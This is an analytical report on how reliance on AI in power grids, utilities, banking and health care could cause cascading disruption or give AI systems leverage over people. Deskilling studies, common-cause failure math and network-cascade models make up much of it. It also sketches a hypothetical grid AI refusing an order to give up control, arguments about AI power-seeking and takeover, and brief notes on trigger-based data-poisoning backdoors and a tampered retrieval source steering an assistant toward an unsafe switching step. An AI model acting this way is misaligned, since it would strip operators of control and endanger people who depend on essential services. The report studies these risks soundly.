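# Dependence on AI in infrastructure: does it expose societies to disruption or to rebellion by AI systems?

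## The question and the argument behind it

Dependence on AI in infrastructure means that essential services, such as electricity, payments and transport, rely on AI systems that nobody could replace quickly. People who write about AI risk raise two worries about this. The first is that a fault in a widely used system might cut off services that millions of people need. The second is that the AI systems that run those services, or the companies and governments that own the systems, might gain power over everyone who relies on the services.

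A power grid shows how the two worries connect. Grids store little electricity, so supply has to match demand from one moment to the next, and a control room keeps them matched. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, lists the operator's tasks as forecasting, scheduling, dispatch (telling power stations how much to produce) and restoring service quickly after a fault. In a hypothetical grid, an AI system has done the forecasting and dispatch for ten years, and two people watch the screens that eight used to work.

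One January evening the system stops sending instructions. The power stations stay at their last settings while people come home and turn up the heating. Demand rises above supply, and the two operators have minutes to estimate the evening's demand, phone the power stations and, if that fails, choose which districts to cut off so that the rest of the grid survives. Neither has done this by hand outside a training exercise. Even estimating demand is hard. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) reports that demand reached 69 gigawatts in the Texas freeze of February 2021, when a typical winter peak was 57 gigawatts and an extreme one was 67.

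In a second version of that evening, the system still works and still dispatches the power stations, but it does not obey an order to give up control of some of them. The operators can disconnect it, but that would put them back in the first version, with the same stations stuck at the same settings and the same few minutes. Switching the system off would do the same damage as a failure, which is why arguments about blackouts keep leading to arguments about power over people, and vice versa.

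Published accounts of present practice describe something much more modest. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, covers machine learning for forecasts and real-time recommendations that human operators use to make decisions. In California, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe a pilot that uses large language models to help coordinate planned maintenance requests. The state's grid operator has wider ambitions. California ISO's *Artificial intelligence exploring its use in grid modernization* mentions working with several vendors to find AI for many of its core market and reliability processes. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) presented the maintenance pilot as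 the first time a US grid operator had deployed AI to streamline its processes. Kroposki, however, notes that energy systems have used AI for decades. These two statements conflict only because "AI" covers so much, so the term must be defined before the argument can start.

### What the terms mean

In this report, AI means systems whose behaviour comes from training on data. These include models that forecast the next day's demand and agents built on language models, which choose their own steps and act through other software. A relay that disconnects a district when the grid's frequency falls below a set value is automation, but it follows a fixed rule that an engineer wrote and other engineers can read. Relays can fail and their failures can spread, so their record is good evidence about blackouts. We can learn little from it about whether AI systems would turn on their operators, because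 relays cannot plan. Demand forecasts are not much better evidence on that question, because the models that make them only output a number, even though their behaviour is learned.

Infrastructure means the systems that supply essential services (electricity, water, communications, transport, payments, health care) and the software that runs them. Dependence is the loss a society would suffer without a system, given what could replace that system and how fast. A fallback is another way of delivering the service when the usual system fails, such as manual operation or a second supplier. Substitution time is how long it takes to restore acceptable service without the lost system.

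On these definitions, a society can use AI heavily but depend on it only a little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grid has to deliver 50 gigawatts. Without the AI system, practised staff using an older dispatch program can deliver 45 gigawatts and return the grid to normal in six hours. The shortfall is 5 gigawatts for 6 hours, or 30 gigawatt-hours. If the staff have retired and the old program no longer runs, the grid delivers only 30 gigawatts and takes three days to recover. The shortfall is then 20 gigawatts for 72 hours, or 1,440 gigawatt-hours, which is 48 times as much. The same AI system does the same share of the work in both cases. The difference in harm would probably be even larger, because a hospital generator may have fuel for six hours but not for three days.

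Disruption is a serious loss of service from a fault, an accident or an attack, and it doesn't require any AI system to have a hostile aim. Rebellion is AI systems acting, together or alone, against their operators' instructions in order to gain or keep control. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly counts an AI system as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan leads towards takeover, and only if the attempt has some realistic chance of success from the system's standpoint. A dispatch system that ignores an order because of a software bug is not seeking control, so this is a case of disruption, though its operators may have no way to tell.

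Leverage is the ability to change another party's choices by being able to withhold or damage something it needs. It is a form of what Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls power-over, roughly the ability to get someone to do what they would not otherwise do. A party that could cut off the electricity has leverage even if it never does so, as long as the other side knows it could.

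### The six premises

The case for worry about both disruption and rebellion comes down to six claims.

1. Reliance on AI deepens. Operators hand over more of the work because AI does it better or more cheaply, and, as MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has it, they do so willingly.
2. Fallbacks decay. Staff lose skills that they never use, and managers stop paying for equipment that sits idle.
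3. Failures spread. One service may bring down another that relies on it (a cascade), or several may fail together because they share a weakness, such as the same underlying model (a common-cause failure).
4. Control of a needed system gives leverage over the people who need it.
5. AI systems could come to use that leverage for ends of their own.
6. Switching the systems off becomes too costly, or takes too long, to work as a remedy.

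Disruption requires only the first three conditions. If a society relies on AI for electricity, has let its manual skills go and has connected everything else to the grid, a bad software update is enough to cause it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the consequences of such a failure depend on which functions it hits, how long it lasts and what alternatives remain. They also stress that showing a route to severe disruption is a much weaker result than showing a route to extinction or to a permanent loss of human control.

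Rebellion by way of infrastructure needs all six. An AI system that runs nothing important has nothing to withhold. Where fallbacks still work, people can turn down a demand and put up with a bad week. Where failures stay local, the rest of the country can send help. Control of a needed system might give little leverage if withholding the service hurt the AI system just as much. A system with no aims of its own makes no demands, however strong its position, and if operators can switch it off cheaply, a threat lasts only until they do. (AI systems might also attack people by some route that has nothing to do with dependence. The six premises do not bear on that.)

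The more premises an argument needs, the less likely they are all to be true, other things equal. If each premise independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the first three would all hold with a probability of about 51 per cent and all six with a probability of about 26 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the premises are not in fact independent. Losing fallbacks both increases an AI system's leverage and makes switching it off more disruptive, so the premises tend to be true or false together, and multiplying their probabilities probably understates the chance of rebellion. Even so, the whole argument cannot be more probable than its least probable premise.

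On present evidence, that premise is probably the fifth. Bales sets out the usual case for it. First, some AI systems will select actions because those actions promote a goal, either because developers want systems they can direct toward goals or because training happens to produce them. Second, money, control over technology and similar resources help with nearly any goal, so these systems will tend to seek them. Bales takes the possibility seriously enough to write a paper on what would follow from it, but he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some steps of the argument and partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

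Some outcomes depend even less on the fifth premise. A company that controls a whole country's dispatch system has leverage even if the system has no goals, because the company has goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another possibility, in which AI doesn't take over abruptly but gradually replaces human labour and thinking across the economy, culture and the state. This weakens voting, consumer choice and the other means by which people now keep all three in check. Reliance on AI, the loss of fallbacks and the difficulty of turning back could then cause all the damage without any person or AI system seizing control.

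### Two replies

Sceptics of the argument often begin by pointing out that connected systems usually recover, as power grids do after blackouts. Operators keep spare capacity and repair crews for this purpose, and they can change their procedures after a bad outage. AI may even help. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the risk of catastrophe seriously, grant that it can improve the detection of problems and the response to them, and that redundancy, diversification and reliable fallbacks can make an automated economy more resilient. If the sceptics are right, failures spread, but not far enough or for long enough to threaten a society. The argument then depends on the second premise. The crews who restarted grids in the past knew how to run them without AI, so their record is a poor guide to what happens once they have gone.

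The other reply is that AI needs people as much as people need AI. AI systems run on chips that people make, in buildings that people keep powered and cooled, and a system that blacked out a country to win a dispute might black out its own servers. Each side could then harm the other, and both would do better out of a deal than out of a fight. Bargaining models of conflict formalize this argument, and their results depend heavily on whether each side can trust the other to keep the deal later. The reply is a strong answer to the worry about rebellion for as long as AI systems cannot maintain themselves with robots and factories of their own. It does not answer the worry about disruption, because mutual dependence cannot deter a software fault.

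### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than computers. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which grew out of his newspaper article "Darwin among the Machines", imagines a country that destroyed most of its machines after a scholar argued that machines would evolve until they ruled their makers. The scholar concedes that people and machines cannot exist without each other, so he proposes destroying only the machines that people can spare. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) keeps the dependence but not the evolving machines. Its characters live underground, each alone in a room, and the Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. When the authorities abolish the respirators that allow people to visit the surface, almost nobody minds. Workers know their own duties, but no one is left who "understood the monster as a whole". The music develops a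 fault and the artificial fruit goes mouldy, and people complain and then get used to it. Then the beds stop appearing, and the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. When everything stops, the heroine's door still opens, because it hangs on a hinge and has no connection to the central power station. The first three premises are enough to end Forster's civilisation, and the Machine never rebels.

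Later writers on AI inherited a version of the argument written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed it in *Wired* magazine in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), after being troubled by the passage in a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski writes that people would drift into dependence, letting machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions gave better results, until running society became too complicated for human minds. At that stage, "turning them off would amount to suicide". He does not claim that people would choose to hand power to machines or that machines would seize it, so in effect he gets from the first premise to the sixth without needing the fifth. He also considers the case in which people do keep control, where the large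 systems belong to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's work. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. He recognised in it the familiar engineering problem of unintended consequences, in which a change to a system with many interacting parts can cascade in ways that nobody predicts.

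## How infrastructure comes to rely on AI

The drift into dependence that Kaczynski described has several steps. An AI tool does some task better or more cheaply than people did, so one organisation adopts it and its competitors follow. Customers and regulators come to expect the better service. Managers then let go of the staff who delivered the old service and drop the procedures they used. Finally, engineers design new systems assuming the tool will always be available.

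*Takeover Not Required*, an essay that MIRI published as its author's view rather than the institute's, argues that AI systems would never need to seize infrastructure, because people will hand it over and profit from doing so. In 2016, for example, Google used a DeepMind AI system to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent. A saving like that is remarkable at first but then becomes the baseline, and engineers start to plan around AI as architects plan around mains electricity. AI also makes it cheaper to replace one AI system with another, since it can convert old data and rebuild old software, so organisations keep moving to the best system they can afford. The essay concludes that any future system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably already run much of the economy, because people connect the most capable system to everything it can improve.

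To show why the process is hard to reverse, the essay uses the example of a hospital that adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Anyone who then wants to remove the AI is proposing to let 100 patients a week die, although nobody accused the hospital of killing people when it saved 100. In this example, the hospital could still save 100 people a week without AI. Suppose it then lets go of the staff who used to do the work, and could save only 60 without AI (an invented figure). Removing the AI would now lead to 140 more deaths a week, 100 from losing the improvement that everyone has got used to and 40 from losing the fallback. A hospital that had kept its old staff in practice would avoid those 40 deaths.

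Hospitals do sometimes go back to working without an AI tool, however. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a three-month trial in her own unit at Stanford of software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Doctors found precancerous growths in 40.1 per cent of examinations with the software and 41.8 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the unit did not keep the software. It had brought no noticeable benefit, and three months is too short for staff to forget how they used to work. The essay's claim that going backwards is never acceptable is plausible for tools with large, visible benefits but too strong for AI tools in general.

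### Trading firms and utilities

The essay's argument about competition rests on a toy example. Two investment firms use equally good AI systems to guide their trading. One has a team examine each recommendation before acting on it. The team asks the AI to explain its reasoning, and runs tests and simulations where the explanation is unclear. The other firm does whatever its AI recommends. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm will make far more money, because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Cautious firms lose out, and the firms that remain let AI act alone.

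This works because faster decisions bring in more revenue and a firm that falls behind loses business to its rival. It also assumes, as the essay states, that the AI is already reliable. While the AI still makes expensive mistakes, the checking team may pay for itself. Firms can also check only some decisions, for example by letting the AI make small trades alone and reviewing the large ones.

A water company, by contrast, usually has customers who cannot buy from anyone else, and it does not sell more water by making decisions faster. Regulators often settle its prices and investment years in advance. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed, between December 2025 and April 2026, 32 managers and other senior staff at 27 Australian organisations that supply communications, energy, or water and sewerage. Formal adoption of AI in these sectors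 is cautious, and the interviews suggest that long planning and regulatory cycles are one reason. One interviewee said that an organisation with five-year planning cycles is "not nimble enough" to take up an emerging technology, and another said that a company on a four-year regulatory cycle could miss its chance if it had not planned the investment early.

At 26 of the 27 organisations, interviewees described staff using public chatbots without approval, and one estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of people did this. Staff had often started before their employer had a policy, and many carried on after it gave them an approved tool. Suppliers also switched on AI features in software that the organisations had approved before it included AI. Most of this use was for office work, such as drafting reports, summarising regulations and some help with code. The interviewees knew of no unapproved agents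 and no unapproved use in safety-critical work, but the researchers accept that senior staff can miss what happens on the front line.

The trading example does not apply directly to utilities, because a water company that checks its AI's advice will not lose customers to a rival. The pressure on utilities comes instead from employees who want to save time and from competing suppliers. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that boards and investors are also pressing for adoption, and that the push has reduced the time for testing and weakened the scrutiny of new vendors. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. He reports that some operators are exploring AI agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Many of these businesses sell into wholesale markets,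 where better and faster bids earn more money, so they are much more like trading firms than a water company is. They will probably hand over control earlier than the monopolies that own the pipes and wires.

Evidence for the later steps, in which staff leave and old procedures disappear, is weaker. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, forecasts that AI will gradually displace human labour, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene or change course. Saving an employee an hour on a report does not replace that employee or anyone in the control room.

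### What AI does in each sector

How much a service would lose without AI depends on the AI's role in it. In an advisory role, AI forecasts or recommends and a person decides. Under supervision, AI acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. In direct control, AI acts and nobody can step in before the action takes effect. In indirect reliance, people used AI to write the software that runs the service, or use it to protect that software from attack, but AI does not run the service itself.

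Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a similar division and suggest where to use each arrangement. They would allow full automation for balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow. They want a person to be able to override the system in predictive maintenance, and they would require a person to approve each step in restoring service after a failure. Their scheme is a recommendation and is not evidence of what operators do now.

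In electric power, the best-documented role for AI is advising operators. The grid operators in Texas and California describe using it for forecasts, recommendations and help with maintenance requests (see the previous section). Lee goes further, claiming that operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, the cycle in which a controller measures a physical process and adjusts it. He names the kinds of site where this is happening but does not say how many there are or what the AI may do without permission. His claim deserves some weight because a security company sees inside many plants, but his account is not detailed enough to estimate a country's dependence on AI.

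An AI system can also come close to control while its official role remains advisory. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, fault reports and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation. The operator is tired and short of time, and accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. The example shows why requiring a person to make the decision may provide less protection than it seems to.

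The most direct evidence on telecoms and water comes from the Australian interviews, which covered seven communications organisations and ten in water and sewerage. In the informal use they describe, AI mostly gives advice, and more to office staff than to the people who run pumps or networks. Sharma and Pursiainen also describe robots and drones that inspect pipes and other equipment, which reduces the need to send people into dangerous places. Pendleton and colleagues go further, writing that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. The difference may partly reflect the countries studied or what each group counts as AI. Calling AI essential is also a claim about what would happen without it, which heavy use alone cannot establish.

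Pendleton and colleagues write that when an AI model fails at a bank, a customer may get an unnecessary fraud alert, whereas a failure at a utility may cut off power or water. This contrast somewhat understates the risk at banks. A clerk can review a fraud alert before acting on it, but a system that blocks suspicious payments on its own acts before anyone has looked at them. If it blocked a whole country's cards by mistake, people could not buy food. The example doesn't show how many decisions banks leave to AI. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not interview banks or hospitals, and they warn that practice there may differ.

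Health care has much better evidence for at least one kind of tool, the polyp-detecting software that Zhou's unit tried. The software only marks a spot on the screen, and the doctor decides whether to remove anything. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 44.7 per cent of examinations with the software and 36.7 per cent without it. Results in everyday practice have varied, including in her own unit. The trials show that the software can help, but not how widely hospitals use it or how they would manage if it were withdrawn.

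### Reliance through software

A utility can depend on AI without buying any, because the suppliers of its billing system, network equipment and security tools may use AI to write the software. ARI, an American advocacy group, says that only a few companies build the models on which other sectors depend, so a weakness in one model can end up in all the code built on it. Thapa and colleagues trace this reliance further back, to the data, cloud services and update channels that each model needs. At the Australian operators, some developers used Anthropic's model Claude to write code, and a few people built their own tools for searching internal documents. Managers learned of these tools only when the people who built them wanted to share them. This work was mostly exploratory and did not go into systems that the operators rely on every day.

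AI-written software and AI-run security create different kinds of dependence. A program written by AI keeps running if the AI becomes unavailable, and problems start when the program breaks. If the supplier's engineers understand the code, they can repair it by hand, though more slowly, but if they have only ever approved what the AI produced, they must first learn how the program works, which adds to the substitution time. Losing AI-run security may cause problems sooner, because a network loses protection as soon as the AI system that monitors it for intruders stops, and attackers can take advantage immediately.

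The share of its code that a technology company attributes to AI is poor evidence of how much infrastructure depends on AI, because it measures only use. To show dependence, one would also need to know whether the company's engineers could maintain the code without AI, and how much of the code runs in systems that supply power, water or payments. A company could write nearly all its code with AI and still have engineers who understand every line, while a small supplier of pump controllers might use AI for one critical program and have nobody left who could fix it.

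### Whether operators keep their skills

Regulation slows the process and, in some places, keeps people involved. The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act does not forbid full automation of such systems. Once its rules for these systems apply, however, developers will have to design them for human oversight, and the overseers will need the necessary competence, training and authority. Where appropriate, a system must also have built-in limits that it cannot override.

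A law can easily require a human operator in the control room, but it is harder to ensure that the operator remains able to run the system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, drawing on research into industrial plants and aircraft. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level quickly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. These skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner. That person takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

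Knowledge also fades, since people are slower to recall what they rarely use. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching can't replace this experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

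Having a person watch the automatic controller does not solve the problem. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. The controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A person cannot check each decision if the controller makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information. Some operators seem to have disliked the arrangement. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual control when no managers were there.

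Her argument is about automation generally. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) is the best-known test of whether AI has a similar effect. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021, and after that the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

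Before the software arrived, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. When the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was more than they found without it but no more than before it arrived.

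This is limited evidence, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the doctors' workload changed over the same period. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity at the centres, and examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. The extra patients came from waiting lists and may have been less likely to have adenomas. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and Zhou considers this omission important because inspection time could strongly affect the result.

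The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres that started with the highest ones, and the researchers acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to come down by themselves. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

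A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. For the seven less experienced ones, they were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, and after adjustment for differences between patients, the last phase was no better or worse than the first. The results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a small loss of skill, but probably not one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies measured different things. Three of the less experienced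 doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their results are weak evidence of how well they coped.

The 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses another reassuring study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years. They found no decline in the doctors' performance in examinations without AI, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. However, the research team included developers of the software. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a general loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result alone did.

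These studies are much less reassuring about control rooms. In all three, the doctors went on examining patients themselves, and in Poland they did so without AI on about half the days, so the disuse that worried Bainbridge hardly arose. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that doctors come to rely on the software and concentrate less when it is off. A dispatcher who has watched an AI system run a grid for ten years has had none of the doctors' practice. Regular manual shifts or simulator sessions could supply some of it, but Bainbridge saw that the automatic systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so few chances to learn from real faults.

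## How failures spread through connected systems

An operator who is out of practice does the most damage when several systems fail at once, because neighbouring regions and backup suppliers then cannot help. Several systems can fail together because they share a weakness (a common-cause failure) or because one failure causes the next (a cascade).

Suppose three neighbouring regions, each with its own grid, forecast demand with the same AI model. The model learned from mild winters, so on a cold January evening it badly underestimates how much heating people will use. All three regions run short of power in the same hour, and they would do so even if no power lines joined them. Now suppose the regions use different models and only one model is wrong. The region that uses it runs short and draws power from its neighbours. The lines between them overload and disconnect, and the neighbours lose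 power too, in an outage that looks the same to customers as the first.

The two mechanisms need separate evidence. If researchers proved that AI models make the same mistakes, a forecasting error shared across regions would look more likely, but we would know no more about whether a fault in one grid can travel to the next. A map of the power lines would help only with the second question. The protections differ too. Disconnecting the lines would stop the cascade but leave the shared forecast wrong. Giving each region a different model would address the shared error, but faults could still spread through the lines. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on shared models, but insist that each step from a local fault to a catastrophe needs its own evidence.

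### One cause, several failures

Reliability engineers use a simple formula, the beta-factor model, to estimate how far a shared weakness reduces the value of backups. Suppose a service has n components, any one of which can keep it running, and each has a probability p of failing. A share b of each component's failures comes from a cause that hits all of them at once. The probability of losing the whole service is then

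P(all n fail) = bp + ((1 − b)p)^n

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the second is the chance that every component fails from a separate cause.

If three systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing and their failures are independent, b is zero and all three fail with a probability of 0.01 cubed, or one in a million. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, b is 0.1. The first term is then 0.001 and the second is less than one in a million, so the total is about one in a thousand, which makes the loss of the service about a thousand times more likely. More backups hardly reduce this risk. A fourth system would lower it to one in a hundred million if failures were independent, but with b at 0.1 it stays at about one in a thousand, because the shared cause disables the fourth system as well.

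AI can lower p and raise b at the same time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the three regions replace their separate forecasting tools with one excellent AI model. Each region's chance of a serious error falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but b rises from 0.1 to 1 because any fault in the model now affects all three regions. Each region has a fifth as many failures as before, but the chance that all three fail together doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. An operator that looked only at its own records would see the clear improvement in its region but not the higher risk of a joint failure.

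The formula is crude because real shared causes often affect only some components, and its results are only as accurate as the estimate of b. For AI, b depends on the kind of failure. If several operators use a model that one company runs in its data centres, an outage at that company cuts off all of them, so b is close to 1 for outages. It is probably lower for errors of judgement, because each operator gives the model different data, and the model may misread one region's weather but not another's. Sabotage could raise b. Thapa and colleagues describe how an attacker can tamper with training data so that a model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. The model passes its tests if the test data lack the trigger, and every organisation that reuses the model then has the same hidden flaw.

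### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Operators who think only of their own service have a reason to choose the same model, even if all of them would do better with different ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove a version of this for hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or buy a ranking from an algorithm, which is more accurate but identical for every buyer. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

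If both firms use the algorithm, the one that goes second must take the second name on the shared list. If both use their own evaluators, their lists will sometimes have different names at the top, and the second firm then gets its own first choice. Under conditions Kleinberg and Raghavan specify, that first choice is better on average than the second name on either list. The algorithm can therefore be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, but not accurate enough to make up for the loss of a second opinion. In that case both firms adopt it and, even when nothing unusual happens, hire worse people on average than if neither had.

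Grid operators do not compete for a single best candidate, so this loss does not carry over to them, but they face the same incentive. Each operator chooses the most accurate tool for itself, and the harm from everyone choosing the same one appears only in their combined results. Even in hiring, the loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out a tight limit on the loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture in such markets does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare.

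Choosing different suppliers lowers b only if their models fail at different times. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 71 language models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and that 349 models gave to another 12,032. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they checked whether the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On the first set, the average pair did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that operators who buy the two best models may get less variety than they would expect from two different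 suppliers.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't estimate b, which depends on how often both are wrong together. They are more relevant to plans to have one AI system check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

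Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge how such studies measure correlation. (Garg also worked on the 2025 study, and Raghavan on the hiring model.) Two models that reason independently will still tend to fail together if some questions are hard for every model. Jo and colleagues reanalyzed largely the same data, estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. Once they accounted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement in the first set of questions disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

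Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the models are independent. When they repeated the analysis with only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models also disappeared, because a question that every OpenAI model gets wrong then looks like a hard question. The correlation returned as they added models from other companies that could answer such questions. In the larger and more varied set, models still grouped by who had built them, not by accuracy or best subjects, which the researchers take as a sign of real monoculture in that set.

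Models that fail together weaken a service that relies on backups, whether the cause is shared training or hard questions. Suppose that 5 per cent of evenings are hard to forecast, that each of three models fails on a fifth of those evenings, and that none fails on the others. Each model then fails on 1 per cent of evenings overall, as in the earlier example. On a hard evening, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 cubed, or 0.8 per cent, even if they fail independently of one another that evening. Over all evenings the chance is 0.04 per cent, which is 400 times the figure for fully independent failures. The cause does affect the choice of remedy, because a different supplier's model helps with shared training but may not help on an evening that is hard for every forecaster.

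Copies of one model are a clearer case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten AI agents running the same model traded on the answers to 50 questions. Together, the ten had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent that one agent managed alone. Ten copies of a model voting on a switching operation would therefore offer little more protection than one copy.

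*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found high correlations between models from different companies as well. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the actual outcome. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so human experts working separately would show correlated errors too. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data.

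These studies make it reasonable to assume that b is well above zero for operators who use the same model, and unwise to assume that it is near zero for those who use different ones. None of the studies tested forecasting or control in a real utility. The correlation also depends on how models are trained. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, though ordinary training often fails to produce such variety unless developers aim for it.

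### One failure that causes others

The best-known model of cascades between infrastructures comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010. The model has two networks with equal numbers of nodes, for example power stations and computers. Links join the nodes at random within each network. Every power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer needs the same station for electricity. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

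The cascade then goes back and forth.

1. Some power stations fail, and the computers that depend on them lose power.
2. With those stations gone, the power network breaks into one large group and many fragments. Stations in the fragments stop working, and so do their computers.
3. The computer network has now lost more nodes and breaks up in turn. Computers outside its largest group stop working, and so do their stations.
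4. The power network breaks up further, and the process repeats until a round causes no new failures or nothing is left.

Buldyrev and colleagues calculate exactly what share of nodes a very large random network can lose before it falls apart. If k is the average number of links per node, a single network keeps a large connected group as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the first failure. For two fully interdependent networks, more than 2.4554/k must survive. With an average of four links per node, a single network falls apart when the first failure removes 75 per cent of its nodes, and an interdependent pair when it removes about 39 per cent.

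The pair collapses abruptly once the initial damage passes the threshold. According to the equations, if 35 per cent of the nodes fail at the start, the cascade stops with about 46 per cent still working. If 40 per cent fail, the working share drops to 53 per cent after the first round, 43 after the second, 39 after the third and 36 after the fourth. It stays a little above 30 per cent for several rounds and then falls to zero, after about fifteen rounds in all. A single network that lost the same 40 per cent would still have 53 per cent working. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, identifies this abrupt collapse as the mark of interdependent networks, since isolated ones decline gradually. An operator watching the pair would get little warning, because most of the damage from a slightly larger shock comes in the final rounds.

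Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, hold a single network together when nodes fail at random. When two networks depend on each other, hubs become a weakness, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network that fails early and causes the hub to fail too.

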